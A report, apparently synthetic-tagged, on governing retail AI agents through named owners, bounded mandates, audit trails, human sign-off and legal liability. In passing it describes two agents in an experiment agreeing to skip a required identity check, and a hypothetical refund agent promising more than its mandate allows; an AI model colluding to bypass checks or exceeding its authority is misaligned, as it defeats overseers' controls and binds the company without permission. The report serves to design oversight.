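# Rules for accountable AI agents in retail: named owners, bounded mandates, audit trails and human sign-off

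## What AI agents do in a retailer, and the four rules

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, which are software functions such as "look up order" or "issue refund". Retailers use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, match prices and reconcile invoices, and some also admit other companies' agents that shop on a customer's behalf. An agent can change an order, a price or a payment with no employee involved at that moment, and companies have begun to govern agents roughly as they govern junior staff. Four rules recur: a named person answers for each agent, the agent may act only within a set mandate, the company records what the agent does, and a person must approve high-risk actions.

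### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from fixed automation

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but it separates two properties that help in sorting retail software. Action-space is the range of things a system can do, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the system can decide how to reach its goal.

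A chatbot that only answers questions can take almost no action. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that most Australian retailers still use rule-based chatbots, which lead shoppers through menus for order tracking and returns. Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings have begun rolling out chatbots that hold open-ended conversations (Woolworths' Olive was mocked for rambling about its "mother"). When such a system fails, the customer gets a bad answer, which can still cost the retailer money under consumer law, but the chatbot has not moved any money or changed an order.

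Fixed automation can have wide reach, but it has no autonomy. A returns system may issue a refund as soon as the warehouse scans a parcel, but a programmer wrote that rule, and every other rule the system follows, in advance. Suppose a customer writes that one of her two lamps arrived broken and that she has already thrown it away. The system would not refund her, because the warehouse will never receive the broken lamp. An agent could look up the order, find the price of a single lamp, ask for a photograph of the packaging and issue a partial refund, even though nobody had specified those steps beforehand.

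The model in an AI agent only produces text. A developer gives it instructions and a list of tools, and the model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs to pass to it. Surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then outputs either another call or a reply. This repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. A retailer can add a check after the model outputs a call and before the software runs the tool.

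The same flexibility makes an agent harder to test than fixed automation, because a slightly reworded complaint can lead to a different sequence of calls. IMDA therefore advises companies to run the same tests several times and on varied data. It also notes that most company deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy, which blurs the boundary between agents and fixed automation.

A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an assistant or an agent. IBM's *Own the agentic commerce experience*, a study released with the main US retail trade body in January 2026, distinguishes the two by how they handle a purchase: an assistant presents options and leaves the shopper to buy, while an agent acts once it has a goal and the right permissions. But PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* uses both terms for Walmart's Sparky. A list of the tools a system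 can call is a better guide to its risk.

### Three kinds of agent in retail

A retailer's agent is one that the retailer deploys to act in its name towards customers, staff or suppliers. The jewellery brand Pandora, for example, has one agent that guides online shoppers and another that handles customer service and passes the conversation to a person when it is going badly, as an executive explained in Modern Retail's *How brands, retailers are using AI*.

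Other agents work in the back office. At the US home-improvement chain Lowe's, an agent compares purchase orders with invoices and corrects discrepancies, according to an interview with the company's head of AI in Modern Retail's *Lowe’s is fighting to prevent AI agent overload*. An agent like this can do harm even though shoppers never meet it. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little. An invoice agent also reads documents that suppliers wrote, so outside text reaches it too.

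Shopping agents, such as Google's Gemini, search or buy on a customer's behalf, and often come from a company other than the retailer. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart item in Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket partway through the sale. Retailers differ on how much they let these agents do. The shopping channel QVC allows them to complete purchases, while Amazon blocks outside agents and builds its own.

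Who controls an agent matters more for governance than what task it does. A retailer chooses the instructions, tools and permissions of its own agents, and can switch them off. It can do none of this with someone else's shopping agent, and can only decide what that agent may do on its site. IMDA says companies find it harder to test for problems when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if they cannot see inside the other system. The four rules therefore apply in full to a retailer's own agents, but the customer and the agent's supplier hold much of what a retailer would need to apply them to a shopping agent.

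### The four rules and the question each one answers

1. Who answers for the agent? A named employee, the owner, answers for its conduct and can change or stop it.
2. What may it do? A mandate states what the agent may do, for whom, up to what limits, and what it may never do.
3. What did it do? An audit trail lets a third person reconstruct the agent's actions, on whose authority it took them and on what information.
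4. Who agreed? A person, the reviewer, gives sign-off before a high-risk action takes effect. An action is high-risk if an error in it would be costly, hard to reverse or harmful to someone's rights or safety.

None of the four rules is much use alone. Without an audit trail, an owner has to answer for events she cannot reconstruct. Sign-off depends on the mandate, because the mandate determines which actions go to a reviewer. If the mandate exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the model may not follow it. To enforce it, a retailer needs a policy check, which is a test in ordinary software outside the model that allows each action, refuses it or refers it to a reviewer before it takes effect.

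### Where the rules come from

Shops applied similar rules to their staff long before they used AI agents. A cashier can refund small sums but must call a supervisor for larger ones, and the till logs each transaction under the cashier's staff number. IMDA argues that companies need to extend to agents the identity management and access control they already use to trace what their staff do. An employee should not be able to give an agent more authority than the employee holds, and the company should record each delegation.

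The analogy has limits. Login systems are generally designed for one unique individual per account, as IMDA notes, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions or start other agents. A cashier also has a job to lose and will usually notice when an instruction makes no sense. A retailer cannot count on either with an agent, so it has to write into its software the limits it used to leave to training and common sense. Agents also work faster, so one that misreads the returns policy could make thousands of bad refunds before someone corrects it, where a cashier would make a handful.

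The American retail industry's own guidance began with AI in general. The National Retail Federation (NRF), the trade body behind the IBM study, issued its *Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Retail Sector* in November 2023, when the new uses it was considering were chatbots, product design and website content. It asked retailers to set up company-wide governance teams that include legal, compliance and marketing staff, to add human oversight where AI monitors people in stores, and to keep a record of which AI tools they used and on what data. That record is a forerunner of the agent register, a company's list of its agents with the owner, mandate, tools and status of each. The principles otherwise differ from the four rules in that they contain nothing on named owners, logs of individual actions or approval before an action takes effect. These omissions are unsurprising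 because the software they covered mostly predicted, recommended or wrote.

By 2026 the subject had shifted to agentic AI. NRF's *Managing and Governing Agentic AI in Retail* (2026), published in March, came out of workshops that the federation and the consultancy PwC held in late 2025 with cybersecurity, technology, legal and business leaders from US retailers. It covers the agents that retailers run internally and those that will browse and buy for shoppers, along with the governance and security that each needs.

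Singapore's framework is the fullest official statement of the controls. The country's digital minister launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). A revised version followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* states that compliance is voluntary, but firms stay legally accountable for what their agents do.

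IMDA asks companies to follow versions of three of the four rules. They should give each agent only the tools and data its task requires, keep audit trails in which nobody can delete the record of a failure, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA is looser on ownership, because it says an agent's identity should link to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, so the owner need not be a person. In one of its case studies, PwC Singapore goes further by making a "use case owner" accountable for the responsible use of its report-drafting system.

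IMDA lists "making payments" among the irreversible actions that can require a person's approval. A retailer that applied this literally would have a person approve every refund. But IMDA also describes an arrangement in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a predefined amount. This arrangement makes a refund agent worth having, because the agent can issue smaller refunds without approval.

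In another case study, Dayos, an enterprise software firm, drew such lines by scoring each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on software licences but gives no error rate, so the case cannot show how well the method works.

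The agreement between these documents is also not fully independent, because some of it repeats the view of one consultancy, PwC. PwC co-organised the NRF's workshops, and its *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) recommends a verified identity, a defined role, task-specific permissions and auditable records for every agent, with more human oversight as autonomy and consequences grow. IMDA cites PwC to support its advice on minimum access and prints the PwC case study.

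### What retailers have made public

No retailer appears to have published all four rules together, although press coverage may miss what companies post on their own policy pages. Lowe's has probably described the most. Its head of AI told Modern Retail that an AI transformation office decides where agents are appropriate, that agents usually start with a person in the loop, that on certain low-risk tasks staff only observe and step in when necessary, and that an in-house platform tracks how agents perform. These practices cover parts of the rules on mandates, audit trails and sign-off. The published interview gives no spending limits and does not cover whether each agent has a named owner.

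Survey evidence suggests that departments tend to hold responsibility for AI. Among NRF (2025) respondents with an AI policy, 91% said technology functions chiefly develop and manage its governance, and 70% also involve legal and compliance teams. Those figures concern AI policy as a whole, so a retailer could well have a named owner for each agent.

Retailers have said more about other companies' agents, where they need to tell customers and suppliers the terms. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target's terms treat purchases by an agent the customer has authorised as the customer's own. James (2026) reports in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* that Walmart has introduced an agent profile feature and updated its agent terms.

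### An invented example: the refund agent

Because so little is on the public record, this section uses an invented example of a full set of rules. In it, a retailer's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day, averaging £40 each and totalling £400,000. The agent may refund up to £100 without human approval. If it wrongly paid 1% of requests, at the average value, the retailer would lose £4,000 a day. Having people check every request to prevent this would take about 333 hours a day at two minutes per request, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

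For example, a customer writes that a £140 coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank, attaches a photograph and asks for her money back. The agent calls "look up order", which returns the price, the delivery date and the payment method. It finds that the returns policy covers damaged goods and calls "issue refund" for £140.

The policy check compares the refund call with the mandate, finds that the amount exceeds £100 and refers it to a reviewer in the returns team. She sees the complaint, the photograph, the order and the proposed amount, and the payment system pays the refund only after she approves it. The audit trail now holds the customer's message, the order data the agent retrieved, the refund call, the result of the policy check, and the reviewer's name and the time of her decision.

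Suppose an accountant finds a month later that the manufacturer should have paid for the refund. The agent register lists the returns manager as owner, so the accountant knows whom to ask. The manager can use the audit trail to work out what happened and, if the same thing has happened in other cases, change the mandate so that the agent checks the manufacturer's warranty first. She did not approve the refund and did not need to know about it at the time.

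If the machine had cost £40, the policy check would have approved the refund in seconds, without a reviewer seeing it. Most requests in the example are handled this way, so the retailer relies mainly on the mandate for protection. A limit of £100 per refund is not enough, because it would allow the same £140 claim to be paid as two refunds of £70, and would permit payments of up to £1 million a day across 10,000 requests. The owner would also have to limit the total refunded per order and per day.

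## Giving every agent a named human owner

When the accountant queried the coffee-machine refund, he or she found the returns manager's name in the agent register. The name was there because the retailer had chosen an owner before launch, given the agent its own identity and kept the entry up to date. It would have been of little use if the manager could not find out what the agent had done, or had no power to change it.

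### Proposing an agent and choosing its owner

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) is a taxonomy of risks and controls for machine identities, the accounts under which software logs in and acts. Before an agent goes live, Kurtz and Krawiecka want the company to write down the business reason for it, name a human owner, specify the least access it needs, carry out a security review and enter it in a register. They acknowledge that nobody has tested their implementation plan over time.

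Lowe's has a fairly developed version of the proposal stage. Its head of AI, Chandhu Nair, told Modern Retail that he worries about "sprawl", meaning narrow, poorly coordinated agents that separate teams build and then struggle to maintain. Sprawl happens because an engineer can easily make an agent by describing a task in plain English and listing the tools to use. Getting an agent to work every time is much harder, and Nair said one might work 20% or 80% of the time. The AI transformation office therefore sorts all agents under one scheme, and they all go through the in-house platform.

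A proposal at Lowe's has to pass four tests. The first two are its expected return and the capital it needs. The third is its risk to the brand, privacy and security, including the risk of adding to sprawl. The last, which Nair called probably the most important, is whether the project has the right "change leader", someone who will rethink the business process around the technology.

The change leader is the closest role to an owner in Nair's account, but Nair described the role as a way to make the technology useful. He did not say that the change leader answers for the agent's mistakes or can switch it off. Lowe's could also make the change leader the agent's owner, but someone who reorganises invoice handling around an agent may well have moved to another project by the time the agent goes wrong.

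RH-ISAC's *The Missing Owner* argues that an agent's owner should come from the business side. RH-ISAC is the group through which retail and hospitality companies share information on cyber threats. The article opens with a hypothetical support agent that issues hundreds of refunds overnight. Each refund follows the rules, with a valid order, a plausible reason and an amount below the approval threshold, but the money goes to the same handful of accounts, which keep sending the same lightly edited complaint. Someone who knows what a normal night of refunds looks like would spot the problem quickly, and that person is more likely to work in returns than in security.

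RH-ISAC proposes making the business unit that requested the agent its named owner, accountable for its scope and renewal. The security team sets the review schedule and can shut the agent down. RH-ISAC borrows this division from how well-run companies already handle service accounts with wide access. It needs two changes to meet the ownership rule. The retailer still has to name a person as the owner, since a business unit is not a person. The owner should also be able to stop the agent, because otherwise she is accountable for refunds that only another department can halt.

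A retailer has to name an agent's owner early. The Australian Government's *AI policy guide and template*, a model policy for organisations to adapt, requires an accountable person for each AI system before the organisation adopts it. An owner named before launch can still refuse a tool or ask for a lower limit, which may be difficult after launch, when other people have already made those decisions.

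### The agent's identity and its register entry

The agent next needs its own identity, much like a staff number, and credentials to prove it. THE Journal's *Report Recommends Separate Governance Model for 'Non-Human Identities'* (2026) explains that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry security body, treats the agent as the identity and a key or token as only something it uses to log in. Ownership is attached to the identity and does not change when a credential is renewed, so the refund agent could receive a new key every hour and the returns manager would still be its owner.

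If the refund agent instead shared an account with the program that updates stock each night, the payment log would show only the account, and the accountant would have to guess which program had acted. Such sharing is common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a CSA survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Respondents could choose several answers: 36% said their organisation gave agents dedicated identities, 43% said it used shared accounts, and 31% said it let agents run under a human user's identity. Only 32% said they could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

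Engineering time is one likely reason. A fifth of Baron's respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login takes four to ten days of work, which makes it tempting to reuse an existing account.

The register connects the identity to the owner. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, which sets rules for Australian government agencies, lists the minimum contents of a register of AI uses. They include a reference number, a description, the stage of the system's life, the owner's name and email address, and risk ratings before and after controls. High-risk uses also need the dates of the last and next reviews. That register lists uses of AI, so it has no field for an individual agent's account. Kurtz and Krawiecka's register does cover access rights and connected systems. An entry for the invented refund agent could combine the two lists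 and add a few practical fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and reference | Refund agent, AG-014 |
| Purpose | Decide refund requests from online customers |
| Status | Live since 2 March 2026 |
| Owner | Janet Pugh, returns manager |
| Deputy | Alan Whitby, assistant returns manager |
| Engineer | Customer systems team, with a named contact |
| Outside supplier | Model provider; contract and support contact on file |
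| Identity | Own account, which no other software uses |
| Credentials | Keys expire after one hour; the platform renews them |
| Tools | "Look up order", "issue refund" |
| Mandate | Version 3: up to £100 per refund without sign-off, with further limits per order and per day |
| Who can stop it | Owner, deputy, security duty desk |
| Receives work from | Customer service agent |
| Audit trail | Location of the records; owner has direct access |
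| Risk rating | High before controls, medium after |
| Last and next review | 1 September 2026; 1 December 2026 |

Each owner needs a deputy because agents work at night and during holidays, when the owner may be unavailable. The mandate's version number lets an investigator check which limits applied on the day of a disputed refund.

*Strategy and oversight*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), requires government agencies to create such a register and name an owner for each AI use the policy covers within 12 months of the policy taking effect. They must then send the register to the DTA every six months. The DTA's *Standard for AI accountability* applies these duties to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, mainly departments and similar bodies, so they do not bind retailers. A retailer could get some of the same discipline by sending its register to internal audit on a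 fixed date. Finding agents that were never registered requires a separate search.

### When the owner moves on

Retailers have high turnover, as RH-ISAC points out, and an agent can easily still be in use after its owner has left the job. Kurtz and Krawiecka treat a change of owner as an event the company must record, just as it must record when the agent's access changes or the agent is retired.

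A retailer could make the transfer of agents part of its procedure for departing staff. When the returns manager resigns, the personnel system searches the register for her name and lists her agents. Her successor reads each agent's mandate and open complaints, then accepts the agent in writing. If nobody has accepted the refund agent by her last day, the retailer pauses it or transfers it to her line manager. Without a deadline, her name can stay in the register for years, and a check that only confirms the field is filled in will miss the problem.

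Ownership also needs renewing even if the owner stays in the job, because the agent may change. RH-ISAC describes how a supplier updates the model, an engineer connects another system, or someone edits the instructions to fix an unrelated bug. Six months later, the agent can do considerably more than it could at launch, though no policy document has changed. Kurtz and Krawiecka propose periodic certification, in which software analyses the agent's behaviour and the owner confirms that its access is still right. For the refund agent, the returns manager would see the current list of tools beside the one she originally accepted.

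### What an owner needs

The Australian template asks for an accountable person with "sufficient understanding of the system" but does not define "sufficient". The Digital Transformation Agency is a little more specific. It says owners should have, or be able to call on, the skills to identify risks in their system, and owners of high-risk uses must be able to manage those risks. The returns manager would need to know which tools the agent can call, that a customer's message can mislead it, and how to follow one case through the audit trail, but she would not have to read code.

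She also needs the authority to stop the agent, and a fallback for when it is off. Checking every request by hand would take about 42 people, and a manager who doesn't have them has a strong reason to leave a faulty agent running. The template requires that people can pause, override or shut down AI systems, and that critical services keep a manual alternative. The retailer could, for instance, go back to its old returns software and let the more complicated claims wait.

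Organisations also don't always have a reliable technical way to stop an agent. In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly withdraw a misbehaving agent's access, and 7% said their organisation had no clear way to do so.

An owner needs time for the work and direct access to the agent's records. An owner who has to ask the engineers for every log will see the agent largely as they choose to present it. The Digital Transformation Agency expects owners to ensure that records make decisions and changes traceable, which is hard to do without access to the system that holds them.

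### The owner and the people around her

The owner of a refund agent answers for its conduct as a whole, including whether its specification was sensible. The engineer who builds it answers for whether it works as specified, and a reviewer answers for the individual refunds she approves. The model's supplier is responsible for what it agreed to in its contract. Under the Australian template, organisations should document the responsibilities of every outside contributor.

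Suppose a reviewer approves a £140 refund based on an obviously doctored photograph. That is her mistake, but if she had only 20 seconds for each case because the returns manager had sent her far too many, much of the responsibility moves to the manager, and perhaps to whoever refused the manager more staff.

The template also separates the senior roles. A senior leader owns the AI policy, the chief executive or the board approves it, and a compliance monitor checks that people follow it. A committee reviews high-risk systems before launch. The board therefore answers for whether the company has a working system of ownership, but directors can't realistically be expected to know the refund agent's limits. The Digital Transformation Agency has a simpler arrangement for its own work, with an accountable owner for each IT system and an executive sponsor for each AI use. The law determines a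 company's liability to a customer, regardless of these internal arrangements.

### How many companies can name an owner

The most direct survey evidence comes from Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026). Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries in February and March 2026, all at organisations with at least 500 staff. Of these, 85% said every AI agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said accountability was clear. If both figures describe the same people, at least 43% reported a named owner for every agent but did not say accountability was clear.

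The meaning of the 85% is uncertain because, in the press release for the survey, Ivanti (2026) describes it as the share with AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place, which is a much weaker claim. The report and its chart both refer to owners, so the figure more likely measures ownership, but the exact wording of the survey question would settle it.

Other surveys that measure more than whether an agent has a named owner find less control. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) found that only 28% of 285 IT and security professionals could trace an agent's actions back to a human sponsor across all their environments, and 21% kept a real-time inventory of active agents. Strata, an identity software company, commissioned the survey.

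Baron asked which team is mainly responsible for how agents log in and what they can reach, and 9% reported no clear owner. That question is narrower than who answers for an agent's conduct, and it asks about a team rather than a named person. The answers on who is responsible when an agent does something unintended are more revealing: 28% of respondents named security or IT, 25% the developers and 18% business or product owners, while 15% did not know. RH-ISAC's business owner is therefore still a minority arrangement.

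The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) found that 51% of respondents named unclear ownership among their most significant pain points. RH-ISAC probably misread this figure when it wrote that 51% of organisations have no clear ownership model for their AI identities, since a company can have an ownership model and still find it painful. Oasis Security, another identity vendor, paid for the survey, which reached 383 IT and security professionals in August and September 2025.

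None of the four samples is specific to retail, and every sponsor sells software that promises better control. The respondents were IT and security staff, so a returns manager who owns an agent would not have been included. Together, the results suggest that naming an owner is now common in large IT departments, but that the owner's authority and the supporting records often lag.

### Whether one person can fairly answer for an agent

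One objection is that no single person determines what an agent does. The supplier trains the model, an engineer writes the instructions, a policy team decides what counts as damage, and a customer supplies the text that sets it all going. Kurtz and Krawiecka class this spread of accountability as a critical risk, because harm that belongs to nobody tends to recur. (Their severity ratings are expert judgements, which they have not checked against incident data.)

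The usual way to share responsibility for an agent is to split the duties in writing. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that agencies consider sharing accountability between business and technology staff, and it lets owners delegate their tasks. But a split can leave some duties undone because each person assumes the other is handling them. It is safer to list who answers for each part and keep one person responsible for the whole.

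Suppose an engineer edits the refund agent's instructions and it starts to treat late parcels as damaged. The engineer answers for the faulty edit. The returns manager, who owns the agent, answers for accepting the change if she did so without asking for test results. Whether or not she is at fault, she must stop the refunds and get the agent fixed, and much of an owner's value lies in that duty.

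One person can properly oversee only a limited number of agents. Jitterbit (2026), a software vendor, surveyed more than 1,500 IT decision-makers and put the average at 28 deployed agents per business. A large retailer could have hundreds. If an owner needs two hours a month per agent to read a sample of cases and check changes, a manager who can spare a day a week has time for about 16. Overseeing 300 agents would take 600 hours a month, nearly four full-time jobs, so a single owner would be signing for many agents she had no time to check.

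A cap on agents per owner follows fairly naturally from this arithmetic. It should be set in hours of attention, since a refund agent needs more than one that drafts shelf labels. There is little evidence on how caps work. IDC's *The Chief AI Officer* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, includes an August 2025 survey of 894 respondents that offered "hard limits on the number of agents deployed" among the planned methods of controlling sprawl. That limit applies to the whole company, so one employee could still own most of the agents.

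Identical copies of an agent can reasonably share one inventory entry. If 300 stores run the same stock agent with the same tools and mandate, one owner can review it once and look for stores where it behaves differently. A store that connects its copy to the ordering system has made a new agent, which needs its own entry. RH-ISAC wants companies with many sites to keep one inventory for all of them. Without it, head office would probably not notice the change.

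The most serious objection is that the owner may be blamed for failures they had little control over. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a related failure, "human oversight nominalism", in which a company assigns someone to oversee an AI system without equipping them to do it.

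A named-owner rule can make this worse. After a bad month of refunds, the company may be tempted to look no further than the owner named in the register, when without the rule it might have examined the supplier, the instructions and the staffing.

A retailer should hold an agent's owner responsible for a fault only to the extent that she could have known about it and stopped it. If she asked for a lower refund limit and the finance director refused, the director should answer for the losses that the lower limit would have prevented. This works only if the retailer keeps a record of her request and the refusal, and if she can decline to own an agent she considers unsafe. If an owner turns out to lack the power to stop faults, it is usually better to give her that power than to excuse her. Excusing her would be fairer than blaming her, but it would leave no one in charge of the agent.

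I don't expect written rules to remove the problem entirely. A manager may have full authority to switch off the refund agent in the week before Christmas and still hesitate because she knows her superiors would disapprove.

### When agents hand work to one another

Giving each agent its own owner leaves nobody responsible for a result that several agents produce together. Suppose a customer reports that a £60 lamp never arrived. The customer service agent passes the claim to the refund agent, which pays £60, and to a delivery agent, which sends another lamp. The customer now has both the money and a lamp, but each of the three owners can show that their own agent acted within its mandate.

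The retailer therefore needs an owner for the process as well. The register would have an entry for missing-parcel claims, with a named person who answers for the combined outcome and can impose a rule across all three agents, such as one remedy per claim. The other owners keep their duties, so the returns manager would still answer for the refund agent if it had paid £90 for a £60 lamp. Ivanti also recommends a named owner for every workflow as well as every agent.

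Australian agencies face a similar choice when one AI product has several uses. The Digital Transformation Agency lets them treat the product as a single complex case, with controls that fit its riskiest use, or register each use separately with its own owner. For a retailer, a single case makes the joint result easier to own but puts heavy controls on harmless steps. Separate entries cost less to run but need the additional process owner.

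The process owner must also be able to see who asked whom for what. Kurtz and Krawiecka treat every handover between agents as a possible gap in accountability, and they want the company to record each one as a separate relationship that software can verify. They cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which, in one run, two agents agreed to skip an identity check in one direction, although their stated policy required it. Ordinary software outside the models, not the agents themselves, should therefore carry out the check and write the record.

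Some agents also start temporary helper agents, which may exist for only a few seconds. IMDA's framework lets an agent's identity link to a supervising agent, so a helper can be traced to a person only if the agent at the top of the chain has an owner. The simplest rule is that a helper belongs to the owner of the agent that started it and can never have wider access than that agent.

The retailer cannot appoint an owner for another company's agent. The customer service manager can still answer for what her own agent accepted from a shopping agent and what her agent did next. For a supplier's agent, the contract can require a named contact with the power to stop it, and the retailer can record that name in its own register.

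## Who answers to the customer in law

Naming an owner settles who inside the company answers for an agent, but it doesn't affect the customer's claim. Her contract for the coffee machine is with the retailer, not the returns manager, so the retailer owes her whatever the law requires. The retailer may later discipline the manager or claim against the software supplier, but neither changes what it owes her.

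The agent's mandate is also often irrelevant. A machine with a cracked tank is faulty, and under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 the buyer can generally reject it within 30 days for a full refund. The retailer would owe her that £140 even if its agent had no power to refund anything. The agent's authority matters when it promises something the customer was not otherwise entitled to.

### When an agent promises more than its mandate allows

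When a human representative makes a promise on a company's behalf, lawyers look for either actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the company has permitted the representative to do. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the representative can do, because of how the company has presented that person.

Suppose a customer bought a £140 coffee machine three months ago. It works well, but she has changed her mind, and the retailer accepts such returns for only 30 days. The refund agent replies that it has approved a full refund and asks her to post the machine back, which costs her £12. If the agent were an employee, a court would work through the following steps:

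1. Did the agent have actual authority? It did not, because the mandate covers refunds of up to £100 without sign-off, and only within the returns policy.
2. Did the retailer present the agent as able to decide refunds? It put the agent on its returns page, under its own name, and invited customers to use it.
3. Was the customer's belief reasonable? She had paid £140, and nothing on the page mentioned a £100 limit.
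4. Did she rely on the promise? She paid the postage and gave up the machine.

The retailer would probably have to pay. It would have a much better case if the agent had promised £14,000, or if the page had stated clearly that a member of staff must approve refunds above £100. An employee cannot normally create apparent authority just by claiming it, because the impression of authority must come from the employer. That rule gives a retailer little protection against its own software, because everything the agent writes appears on the retailer's site under the retailer's name.

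The policy check would not have prevented the problem either. It would have referred the £140 payment to a reviewer, but the agent made the promise in the text of a reply, without calling a tool. The reviewer could block the payment, but that would leave the retailer in breach of the promise.

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, built its Agentic Scope of Authority Framework around the gap between the two kinds of authority. Under the framework, each agent has an executive owner, called the "designated principal", and people write the agent's core mandate. The software platform holds purchases above a set limit, such as $10,000, for a supervisor and enforces a list of contract terms the agent may never accept.

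The framework's most useful advice is to treat an agent's title, its logo and any notice about human approval as legal decisions. An agent that signs its messages "VP of Procurement" appears to have wider powers than a "Junior Clerk", even if both run under the same technical limits. Thoughtworks also has the platform add a notice of the agent's limited powers to its messages. A supplier that had read this notice would struggle to argue that it thought the agent could commit the company to a $50,000 order.

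Notices are likely to be less effective against shoppers. A UK retailer cannot use one to remove a customer's statutory rights, and an unfair term does not bind a consumer. A warning that answers may contain mistakes is also hard to reconcile with using an agent to tell people whether they will get their money back.

### How courts have treated software

Courts have generally been unwilling to treat software as an agent in the legal sense, although Thoughtworks claims that apparent authority "applies identically" to AI agents. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), the English High Court held that an automated system for forming insurance contracts could not be an agent, because only a person with a mind can be one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) similarly classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

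Courts have ruled against companies that refused to honor transactions made by computers. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a car policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that a computer does only what people have told it to do. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to cancel trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Almost every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract without any person reviewing it. The Act treats these agents as tools, despite their name.

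Treating the agent as an instrument may well be stricter on a retailer than treating it as an employee. Whatever an instrument says counts as said by the retailer, so a court need not ask whether the agent exceeded its authority. Under either approach, a mandate the customer has never seen is a poor defence. The retailer can still plead mistake in some cases. For example, a customer who knows that £1 is the wrong price for a £900 television usually cannot insist on buying it at that price.

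*Bockhorst* and *Quoine* both concerned programs that followed fixed rules, and the court in *Quoine* looked to what the programmer knew when writing the code. That method is harder to apply to a language model, which can promise a refund that no programmer considered. Courts seem unlikely to excuse a retailer for that reason, since doing so would favour companies with less control over their software, but the higher courts have not yet settled the point.

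### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the most widely cited chatbot ruling, rested on negligent misrepresentation rather than authority. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case on that basis, which means that a business failed to take reasonable care that what it told a customer was accurate.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not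 pay.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers characterised this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, wording that is often wrongly attributed to the airline, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

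Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligently made, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted all of this. The airline could not show why a customer should trust its bereavement page more than its chatbot, or why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It also cited contract terms in its tariff without supplying a copy.

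Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. (The itemised fares and taxes in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in the addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

The decision has little weight as precedent. A small-claims tribunal decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, Sookman (2024) described it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

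A careful retailer may also have a defence to a negligence claim. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, but a retailer with thorough test results could argue that it had taken reasonable care. The customer may also recover less, because damages for misrepresentation aim to put her where she would have been without the false statement. The shopper with the unwanted coffee machine might get back only the machine and her £12 postage. If the agent's promise bound the retailer as a contract, she could claim the full £140 without proving carelessness.

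### What UK regulators expect of a retailer's own agent

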